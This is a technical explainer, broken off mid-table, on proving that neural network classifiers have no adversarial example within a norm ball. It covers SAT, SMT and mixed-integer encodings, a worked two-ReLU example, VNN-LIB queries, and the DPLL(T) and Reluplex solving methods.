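# Proving that a neural network has no adversarial example in a norm ball: SAT and SMT verification and its limits of scale

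## Adversarial examples and the norm ball around an input

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. Much of the work concerns the local robustness of image classifiers, which means that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters the class the network assigns to it. A slightly altered image that does change the class is an adversarial example. Once the network, the image and the permitted size of the change are fixed, whether an adversarial example exists is a yes-or-no question. It therefore suits SAT and SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability, and SMT, satisfiability modulo theories, adds arithmetic. However, the search can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

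### What a ReLU classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels. The image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The networks that matter most for exact verification need only two operations, both described in the background section of *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025). An affine layer maps its input x to Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer then applies max(0, z) to each entry z, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network alternates these layers and ends with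 an affine one, whose outputs are the scores. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Finding the worst input within one linear piece is easy, but the number of pieces makes verification hard.

### How adversarial examples came to light

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean length, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they approximated it by numerical optimisation. For every network and sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that the eye could hardly tell from the original.

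Random noise did far less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not built against. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues built against one digit classifier caused an error rate of 20.3% in another with smaller layers, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in that second network.

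*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a linear function is enough to produce adversarial examples. If each of a linear neuron's n inputs moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The rise grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output rises by about 0.96. If the same shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by less than 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to derive a fast gradient attack.

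Researchers still dispute what causes adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list several rival explanations and add a geometric one. They also observe that neural networks remain far less robust than human vision after a decade of work. Verification can proceed without resolving the dispute, because the question of whether a particular network has an adversarial example near a particular image makes sense under any of the explanations.

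### The norm ball in pixel values

"Near" needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is an L_p norm. The L_p ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x in that norm is at most ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε }

In practice p is 1, 2 or ∞. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the scale from 0 to 1 a radius of 8/255 means eight steps. What those eight steps permit depends heavily on the norm:

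| Norm | Distance | Largest change if one value moves | Largest change if all 3,072 values move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 8 steps | 0.003 of a step each |
| L_2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 8 steps | 0.14 of a step each |
| L_∞ | largest single change | 8 steps | 8 steps each |

In the L_∞ ball of radius 8, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image can independently change by up to 8 at the same time. The L_1 ball of the same radius would allow at most eight values to change by one step each, and the L_2 ball would allow at most 64.

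A given ε allows much less change in L_1 and L_2 than in L_∞, so researchers use larger radii for those norms. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robustly trained classifiers with ordinary ones, uses 8/255 in L_∞ and 0.5 in L_2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L_∞ for ImageNet's larger images. On CIFAR-10, an L_2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 2.3/255 at once. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for robustness testing, uses L_1 radii from 1 to 10. A claim of robustness at some ε is therefore incomplete without the norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes both ε and the norm in the specification.

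The early argument for the L_∞ ball was based on measurement precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to differences that the sensor cannot record. The radii now in use are several times larger and rest on the assumption that a human would give every image in the region around the input the same label. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), one of the first applications of SMT to image classifiers, made this assumption explicit. The assumption does not establish whether the ball describes the changes that a deployed system will meet.

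Huang and colleagues also used the fact that pixel values are discrete, which makes the ball finite, so in principle it could be searched exhaustively. But it holds too many images to check one by one. If no pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image is close to 0 or 255, each can take 17 integer values within eight steps, so the L_∞ ball around the image holds 17^3072 images, roughly 10^3780. Most verifiers instead treat the inputs as real numbers and reason about the ball as a continuous region.

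### Local robustness, margin and robustness radius

Write f_i(x) for the score of class i, and let y be the correct class of an input x that the network classifies correctly. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for every x′ in B(x, ε): argmax_i f_i(x′) = y

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. Some works compare x′ with the true label, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) does, and others, De Palma and colleagues among them, with the network's own answer at x. The two versions agree whenever that answer is right. When it is wrong, a network can satisfy the second version by being wrong throughout the ball.

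The margin turns the comparison of classes into a single number, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x′)

The network is locally robust exactly when the smallest margin in the ball is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as a failure here. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem, and any guaranteed positive lower bound on the minimum proves robustness.

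The robustness radius is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example:

r(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖_p : m(x′) ≤ 0 }

Local robustness at radius ε holds if and only if ε < r(x). The value of r(x) varies from input to input. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that r(x) should be large for an input deep inside the region of its class, but that a tiny value may be acceptable for an input close to the boundary between two classes.

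A network's ordinary accuracy gives little indication of its robustness. One network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share classified correctly throughout the L_∞ ball of radius 8/255, is 0%. They measure robust accuracy with attacks, so any figure above zero is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. The 0% is exact, since every image has a known adversarial example. Networks trained for robustness do better. Those in *VanillaBench* classify 27% to 64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at the same radius, but all have lower ordinary accuracy than a conventionally trained network of the same architecture.

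Networks with almost identical accuracy can also differ widely in how often they can be proved robust. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a verifier on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image and an L_∞ radius of 0.007. The share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify, since an image counts as unproved if the verifier runs out of time.

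Local robustness also gives no guarantee for inputs outside the ball. No useful classifier can be strictly robust at every possible input, because wherever two classes meet, some inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are less than ε apart. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) handles this by adding an extra class, meaning "cannot be certified", which the network assigns to inputs near a boundary. Other definitions of global robustness exist, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreement among them. A property of all inputs also covers meaningless noise, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) acknowledges, and is much harder to check. Most verification therefore checks one ball at a time.

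### A network with two ReLUs

A network small enough to verify by hand makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The score of class A is always 1, and the score of class B is h1 + h2. At the input (0, 0) both ReLUs output 0, so the network answers A, which we take to be correct. The margin at any point is

m(x1, x2) = 1 − h1 − h2

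and the question is how small it can become in the L_∞ ball around (0, 0), the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε.

For any two numbers a and b, max(0, a) + max(0, b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Setting a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 gives

h1 + h2 = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

Inside the square, none of the four terms can exceed 2ε. The point (ε, 0) reaches that limit because both ReLUs output ε there. The minimum margin over the ball is therefore 1 − 2ε. It falls to zero at ε = 0.5, which is the robustness radius.

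At ε = 0.4 the smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is locally robust. At ε = 0.6 the smallest margin is −0.2, and (0.6, 0) is an adversarial example because h1 and h2 are both 0.6, class B scores 1.2, and the network classifies it as B.

The radius is also 0.5 in the L_1 and L_2 norms. Balls of radius ε in those norms lie inside the square, so they contain no point worse than (ε, 0), which belongs to all three balls. On real images, though, the radius usually changes with the norm.

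### What a verifier can return

Given a network, an input and a radius, a verifier returns a proof of local robustness, a counterexample (here, an adversarial example), or no answer. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers negate the property and search for an input that violates the original. SAT means the search found such an input, so the property is false. UNSAT means no such input exists, so the property is proved. For the two-ReLU example, the correct verdict is UNSAT at ε = 0.4 and SAT at ε = 0.6.

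A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a SAT or an UNSAT verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never gives an answer is sound. Useful incomplete verifiers rely on bounds that are valid but sometimes too loose. In the example, h1 and h2 are each at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This bound proves robustness at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.4 it is −0.6 and the result is inconclusive, even though the property holds.

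Random testing, by contrast, can miss adversarial examples that exist. At ε = 0.51, they fill only about 1% of the square, so a hundred random points would all miss them more than a third of the time.

A false counterexample is easier to catch than a false UNSAT verdict, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while an UNSAT verdict offers no single input to inspect. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

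Completeness holds only if the verifier has enough time. De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers routinely stop at a time limit on large networks, which makes a complete method incomplete in practice.

Repeated queries can also locate the robustness radius. If the solver returns UNSAT at 0.4 and SAT at 0.6, the radius lies between those values, and a query at 0.5 halves the interval. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) treats this as a standard use of verifiers and speeds it up by reusing what the solver learned in earlier queries.

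Attacks typically follow gradients towards a nearby misclassified input, and the distance they return is an upper bound on the true radius, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states for attacks that minimise this distance. Lipschitz methods compute a lower bound by combining the margin at the centre with a limit on how fast the scores can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, describes the result as a guaranteed radius within which the prediction cannot change. A SAT or SMT solver searches the ball for a point where the margin is zero or less, and if it runs to the end, it either finds such a point or proves that none exists.

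## Writing local robustness as a satisfiability question

A satisfiability solver looks for one set of values that makes a formula true, whereas local robustness is a statement about every input in the ball. The solver therefore receives the negated property:

there is an x′ in B(x, ε) and a class i ≠ y such that f_i(x′) ≥ f_y(x′)

Giving the solver the property without negating it would be useless. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.6, a query for a point in the square where class A beats class B could return (0, 0), which is correct but doesn't show which class wins at (0.6, 0).

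The comparison is "at least as high" because a tie counts as a failure here. Some encodings, including the one in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), require a strictly higher score. The two versions differ only when the smallest margin in the ball is exactly zero. In the two-ReLU example, this happens at ε = 0.5, where the first version is SAT and the strict version is UNSAT.

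### SAT, SMT and linear real arithmetic

In a SAT problem, every variable is either true or false. Solvers usually expect the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is a set of variables or negated variables joined by "or". The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) is satisfiable, since setting b to true satisfies both clauses. Adding a third clause, ¬b, makes it unsatisfiable, because b must then be false, which leaves the first clause true only if a is true and the second only if a is false. Every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst SAT problems, but as Jia and Rinard note, good heuristics let solvers handle problems of industrial size.

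SMT allows statements from some mathematical theory to stand where a Boolean variable could. For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define its basic statements as comparisons of the form

c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … + cn·xn ⋈ d

where ⋈ is =, ≤ or ≥, the x's are real variables, and the c's and d are rational constants. A formula may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. A trained network satisfies this restriction because its weights no longer change.

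When linear statements are joined only by "and", the problem is a linear program, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves efficiently even with many variables. Each "or" gives the solver a choice between alternatives, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of "or"s.

### Building the formula from the network

The formula has one variable for each input, one for each class score and two for each hidden neuron. A hidden neuron's two variables are z, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and h, the ReLU's output.

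An affine layer contributes one linear equation per neuron. A layer that connects the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 100 neurons therefore adds 100 equations, each with up to 3,072 weighted inputs. A ReLU contributes a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)

The cases overlap at z = 0, where both give h = 0, so the overlap does no harm. In SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote the same thing as an if-then-else expression:

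```
(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

The last part of the formula is the condition on the scores, a disjunction over all classes other than y:

s_1 ≥ s_y ∨ s_2 ≥ s_y ∨ … (one comparison for every i ≠ y)

For CIFAR-10 that makes nine comparisons, which a verifier can also split into nine separate queries. A single SAT result then refutes the property, while a proof needs UNSAT from all nine. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* gives timings for this kind of split. The network had five outputs, and the property was that none of its scores would change by a given amount or more within the ball. On five machines the slowest proof took 9,145 seconds, compared with 38,161 seconds for the sequential run. The split saved no time on a query where the solver found a counterexample after five seconds either way.

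Kuper, Katz and colleagues point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that, apart from its activation functions, a network is a conjunction of linear formulas. Each ReLU adds one disjunction. The length of the formula grows in proportion to the number of weights, but the number of activation patterns doubles with each ReLU, reaching about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues therefore built Reluplex, a solver that treats the ReLU as a basic relation and splits it into cases only when necessary.

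### The two-ReLU example written out

At ε = 0.4 the complete formula is the conjunction of these lines:

- −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4 and −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- (z1 ≥ 0 ∧ h1 = z1) ∨ (z1 ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0)
- (z2 ≥ 0 ∧ h2 = z2) ∨ (z2 ≤ 0 ∧ h2 = 0)
- s_A = 1
- s_B = h1 + h2
- s_B ≥ s_A

At ε = 0.6 only the first line changes, to −0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and −0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6. With two classes, the disjunction over other classes has shrunk to a single comparison. Two ReLUs have four activation patterns, and under each of them the formula is purely linear:

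| Active ReLUs | Condition for s_B ≥ 1 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 ≥ 1 | impossible, 2·x1 is at most 0.8 | holds at (0.6, 0) |
| only the first | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | impossible, the sum is at most 0.8 | holds at (0.5, 0.6) |
| only the second | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | impossible, the difference is at most 0.8 | holds at (0.5, −0.6) |
| neither | 0 ≥ 1 | impossible | impossible |

To return UNSAT at ε = 0.4, the solver has to rule out all four rows. At ε = 0.6, it can stop at the first row that has a solution.

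### What the norm changes

Only the lines that describe the ball depend on the norm. The L_∞ ball is the simplest, with two bounds per input:

x_j − ε ≤ x′_j ≤ x_j + ε

A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 of these bounds. Restricting the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 tightens some of them without adding more.

The L_1 ball limits a sum of absolute values, and an absolute value is not linear. One auxiliary variable d_j per input gets around this:

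d_j ≥ x′_j − x_j, d_j ≥ x_j − x′_j, d_1 + … + d_n ≤ ε

The first two inequalities make d_j at least as large as the change in input j, so the changes add up to at most ε. Conversely, for any x′ in the ball, the solver can set each d_j to the size of the change in input j. The formula gains n variables but no disjunctions. For the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, the first line becomes d1 ≥ x1, d1 ≥ −x1, d2 ≥ x2, d2 ≥ −x2 and d1 + d2 ≤ 0.4.

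The L_2 ball is different. Its condition is

(x′_1 − x_1)² + … + (x′_n − x_n)² ≤ ε²

which multiplies variables by themselves and so leaves linear arithmetic. Some optimisation solvers accept quadratic constraints of this kind. A solver limited to linear arithmetic can search the L_∞ ball of the same radius, which contains the L_2 ball. An UNSAT verdict there carries over, but a SAT verdict may come with a point outside the L_2 ball. In high dimensions the box is far too generous: with 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.5, its corners lie at an L_2 distance of about 27.7 from the centre.

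### The mixed-integer version

Mixed-integer linear programming minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. It has no "or", so a binary variable has to express the choice between the two cases of a ReLU. Suppose that z stays between l and u throughout the ball, with l < 0 < u. Let a be 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and require

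- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second line gives h = z. The first line then makes z non-negative. When a = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive. The remaining lines have no effect in either case because z always lies between l and u.

Optimisation researchers call these big-M inequalities because they commonly use one very large constant M in place of all the separate bounds. Katz and colleagues used that form when they gave their queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Only an unstable ReLU needs a binary variable, because the encoding is h = z if l ≥ 0 and h = 0 if u ≤ 0. In the two-ReLU example, both ReLUs are unstable for every ε above zero, since z1 and z2 range from −2ε to 2ε. The solver can then minimise s_y − s_i for each other class i and return the smallest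 margin, whereas a satisfiability solver returns only whether the query is satisfiable.

How fast it does so depends on the bounds. Solvers of this type begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. That turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose optimum can never exceed the true smallest margin. With a free to vary, the inequalities allow h to be as large as

u·(z − l) / (u − l)

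so loose values of l and u make the result loose as well. Take the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.3, where l = −0.6 and u = 0.6. Each h is then at most (z + 0.6)/2, and h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 0.6, which never exceeds 0.9. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the first linear program already proves local robustness. With M = 100 in place of the true bounds, the same calculation allows h1 + h2 to reach 100.3. The bound on the margin is −99.3, and the solver has to start fixing binary variables one by one.

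An M that is too small is worse. At ε = 0.6, an M of 0.4 would limit z1 and z2 to between −0.4 and 0.4, so class B could score at most 0.8. The solver would return UNSAT even though (0.6, 0) is an adversarial example.

The bounds depend on the ball, so a verifier has to compute new ones for every image. Jia and Rinard list this among the drawbacks of the mixed-integer approach. They also say that tighter bounds on hidden neurons sped up the exact verification of convolutional digit classifiers, which Tjeng and colleagues had achieved first. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, still applies the mixed-integer approach to smaller networks, with bounds that another part of the tool has already tightened.

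### Finding the robustness radius by repeated queries

Balls around the same input are nested, so an UNSAT result at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a SAT result also holds at every larger one. Repeated queries can therefore bracket the robustness radius. In the two-ReLU example, starting with a bracket from 0.4 to 0.6, the query at 0.5 returns SAT because of the tie, and the queries at 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875 return UNSAT. These four queries reduce the bracket's width from 0.2 to 0.0125.

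A SAT verdict often shrinks the search interval by more than half, because the solver also returns an adversarial point. If it returns (0.55, 0) at ε = 0.6, the upper end of the interval drops to 0.55.

Katz and colleagues ran such queries on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, at five inputs and five L_∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For two of the inputs, the robustness radius lay between 0.025 and 0.05. The other three were still robust at 0.1, so the queries gave only a lower bound on their radii. Query times varied widely. At one of those three inputs, the proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for radius 0.1. If a query near the true radius runs out of time, the range known to contain it stays wide even after more queries.

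A mixed-integer solver can skip the search by treating ε as a variable and minimising it, subject to some other class scoring at least as high as y. Its bounds l and u must then hold for the largest ball considered, so they are looser than they would be for a single small ball.

### Binarised networks as pure Boolean formulas

If every number in a network has only two possible values, the formula needs no arithmetic theory, and an ordinary SAT solver can handle it. Binarised networks come close to this, since their weights and the outputs of their hidden neurons are all −1 or 1. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) constructed what they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network. Each block of a binarised network computes weighted sums, shifts and rescales them with constants learned in training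 (batch normalisation), and keeps only the sign.

Those constants are real numbers, but they disappear from the formula. One of Narodytska and colleagues' small examples has a neuron with inputs x1 and x2, weights 1 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. With the batch normalisation they specify, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

0.12·(x1 − x2 − 0.5) + 0.212 ≥ 0

which simplifies to x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27, rounded to two decimals. Since both inputs are −1 or 1, the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2. The neuron therefore outputs −1 in a single case, when x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. Reading 1 as true and −1 as false, its output v is equivalent to x1 ∨ ¬x2, and three clauses express that exactly:

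(¬v ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (v ∨ ¬x1) ∧ (v ∨ x2)

A neuron with n inputs outputs 1 when at least b of n literals are true, where each literal is an input or its negation and b comes from rounding the threshold. Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with five fully connected layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For up to 95% of the images they considered, they either found an adversarial example or proved that there was none.

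Counting is awkward to express in clauses. Jia and Rinard say that the encoding used in that earlier work grows in proportion to n·b for a neuron with n inputs and threshold b. With 784 inputs, one per pixel of an MNIST image, and a threshold of 392, n·b is about 307,000. Their modified solver, MiniSatCS, instead stores each counting constraint as a single object and keeps a running total of its true and false literals. If a constraint allows at most b true literals and b are already true, the solver immediately sets the rest to false. In their measurements, this made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

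The L_∞ ball must also be encoded with Boolean variables. Jia and Rinard round each input value to a grid and write its level as the lowest level plus a sum of Boolean variables, t_1 + t_2 + .... Extra clauses force the true variables to come first, so each level has only one representation. On the 8-bit grid, a radius of eight steps gives 17 levels and needs 16 variables per input value. They also used a coarser grid with steps of 2ε, which usually leaves two levels and a single variable.

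Jia and Rinard's system verified binarised networks 338 to 2,441 times faster than a leading exact verifier could verify real-valued networks of the same architecture, and in most cases it proved a comparable share of images robust. The speedup came only partly from the solver, because they also trained the networks to be easy to verify. A new way of removing weights made verification two to five orders of magnitude faster than the usual method did, and a penalty on high thresholds made it up to thousands of times faster still. A binarised network trained without regard to verification would not get the same speedup. Accuracy is also a limitation. One of their small convolutional networks classified only 55.22% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even without training for robustness.

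SAT solvers can usually write out a proof of an UNSAT verdict for a separate program to check, but the standard proof format does not support the custom counting constraints in MiniSatCS. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) explains that MiniSatCS's UNSAT verdicts therefore could not be certified without further work.

### Quantised networks

Many deployed networks compute with small integers, often of 8 bits. An exact encoding of such a quantised network represents every number as a bit-vector, a fixed-length list of bits, and reproduces the hardware's arithmetic, including where it rounds or cuts off a result. SMT solvers have a theory of bit-vectors and typically translate bit-vector constraints into clauses, one logic gate at a time. An UNSAT verdict then applies to the integer computation the device performs, whereas linear real arithmetic describes an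 idealised network without rounding.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić asked whether quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones or whether researchers had put less work into the tools. The translation from SAT that proves the real-valued problem NP-hard also works for quantised networks. The quantised problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the condition on the outputs can be a formula over bit-vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time, and most theorists believe it contains problems harder than any in NP.

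This result applies less directly to local robustness, because it concerns a broad family of output conditions, while local robustness only compares scores. When all numbers are 8-bit, the local robustness question is in NP, because a proposed adversarial example is short and anyone can check it by running the network. Bit-exact verification still takes a lot of computation in practice, because every multiplication becomes a small circuit and every rounding step adds cases that the real-valued formula does not have.

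### VNN-LIB, the common query format

Until 2020 each verifier had its own format for networks and properties, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. Today most read the network from a file in ONNX, a general exchange format for neural networks, and the query from a file in VNN-LIB. The query contains no weights and no ReLUs. It only constrains inputs and outputs, and the verifier builds the rest of the formula from the ONNX file. In version 2.0 the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4 looks like this, after an opening line that gives the version:

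```
(declare-network twoReLU
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Indices start at zero, so Y[0] is the score of class A and Y[1] is the score of class B. The last line is the negated property. Specifications in VNN-COMP likewise describe a counterexample.

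Version 1.0 had no declarations. By convention, variables beginning with X were inputs and those beginning with Y were outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list the problems this caused. The language had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants. A query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. The language did not specify whether numbers were real or floating-point, or define the mathematical question that a query expressed.

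In December 2025, Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* announced a version with a formal grammar and a type system. This version defines a query as the question of whether some assignment of inputs makes all the assertions true. Queries can now refer to several networks and to the values of hidden neurons. A query about global robustness, which compares a network's outputs at two different inputs, can declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file first, and the solver could not reuse the bounds it had computed for one copy on the other.

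The word "real" in the example is one of the new types. According to Roy and colleagues, it explicitly allows the solver to ignore floating-point rounding, which many solvers had been doing implicitly. A query that declares float32 instead covers the arithmetic the network will run on.

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, began using the new version in 2026, when every benchmark in its regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these specifications and fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered a construct they did not support.

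## How an SMT solver decides the question

The simplest exact method goes through the activation patterns one at a time. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, active or inactive, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the highest score that class B reaches under that pattern. For the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, the program for the pattern with both ReLUs active is

maximise 2·x1, subject to −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4, −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0

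The maximum is 0.8, at (0.4, 0). The programs for the other three patterns, whose scores the previous section listed, return 0.8, 0.8 and 0. All four maxima are below 1, the value an adversarial example needs, so the verdict is UNSAT.

The method always reaches the right verdict, but a proof for a network with n ReLUs takes 2^n linear programs. Many of these programs rule out their patterns for the same reason. In the example, when the first ReLU is inactive, class B's score is just h2, which never exceeds 0.8 whether or not the second ReLU is active. A single check on the first ReLU could rule out both patterns. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a contradiction that involves only 20 of them rules out 2^280 patterns.

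### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers look for such contradictions with the DPLL(T) architecture. DPLL is the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm, a SAT procedure from the early 1960s, and T is the theory. A SAT engine works on a Boolean outline of the formula, in which one variable stands for each linear statement. A theory solver checks whether the statements the engine has chosen can all be true at once.

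The SAT engine picks a trial value for one variable and works out what follows. If every literal but one in a clause is already false, the engine sets the last one to true, which is called unit propagation. The theory solver then checks the linear statements chosen so far. If they contradict each other, it returns the ones that conflict. The engine adds a clause, called a learned conflict, that forbids this combination for the rest of the search. It then undoes the trial values that led to the contradiction and continues.

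For the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, let r1 mean that the first ReLU is active and r2 that the second is. Suppose the formula also contains the bounds h1 ≤ 0.8 and h2 ≤ 0.8, which follow from the size of the square. The search can then run as follows:

1. The engine guesses that r1 is false. Then h1 = 0, so h2 would have to be at least 1, which its bound forbids. The engine learns the clause r1.
2. Unit propagation makes r1 true. The engine guesses that r2 is false, which fails for the same reason, and it learns the clause r2.
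3. With both ReLUs active, class B scores 2·x1, which is at most 0.8. The engine learns ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2.

No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the solver returns UNSAT after three checks instead of four. Without the two extra bounds, the first check would find no contradiction, because nothing would limit h2 until the engine had also chosen a state for the second ReLU. The engine would then have to check all four patterns. When Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU as a plain disjunction, the SAT engine likewise tended to enumerate the cases, which limited the approach to very small networks.

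### Simplex

The theory solver for linear arithmetic is usually a form of the simplex method. It keeps a current value for every variable and changes those values until they respect all equations and bounds. For the two-ReLU example, the equations are

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- s_B = h1 + h2

The variables on the left are basic, and their values follow from the non-basic variables on the right. At the start every variable is 0, which satisfies the equations but may break some bounds.

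Simplex has two operations. An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by rewriting an equation. To raise s_B, for instance, simplex first pivots by rewriting the third equation as h1 = s_B − h2, which makes s_B non-basic, and then updates s_B.

Pivoting also shows when the constraints have no solution. If a basic variable is too small and every variable in its equation is already at the bound that makes the basic variable largest, no values within the bounds can satisfy the equation, and the solver returns UNSAT. For example, with both ReLUs active at ε = 0.4, the equations reduce to s_B = 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 0.4, s_B is at most 0.8 and cannot reach 1.

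### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends this procedure to handle ReLU constraints directly. Each ReLU keeps its two variables from the encoding, z, which connects it to the previous layer, and h, which connects it to the next. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. Reluplex also lets h temporarily differ from max(0, z), and later repairs the pair by changing either variable.

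At ε = 0.6, Reluplex can find an adversarial example in the two-ReLU network without choosing a state for either ReLU. It must find values with s_B at least 1 and both inputs between −0.6 and 0.6. The run below leaves out the auxiliary variables that Reluplex adds to each equation.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | s_B | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s_B is below 1 |
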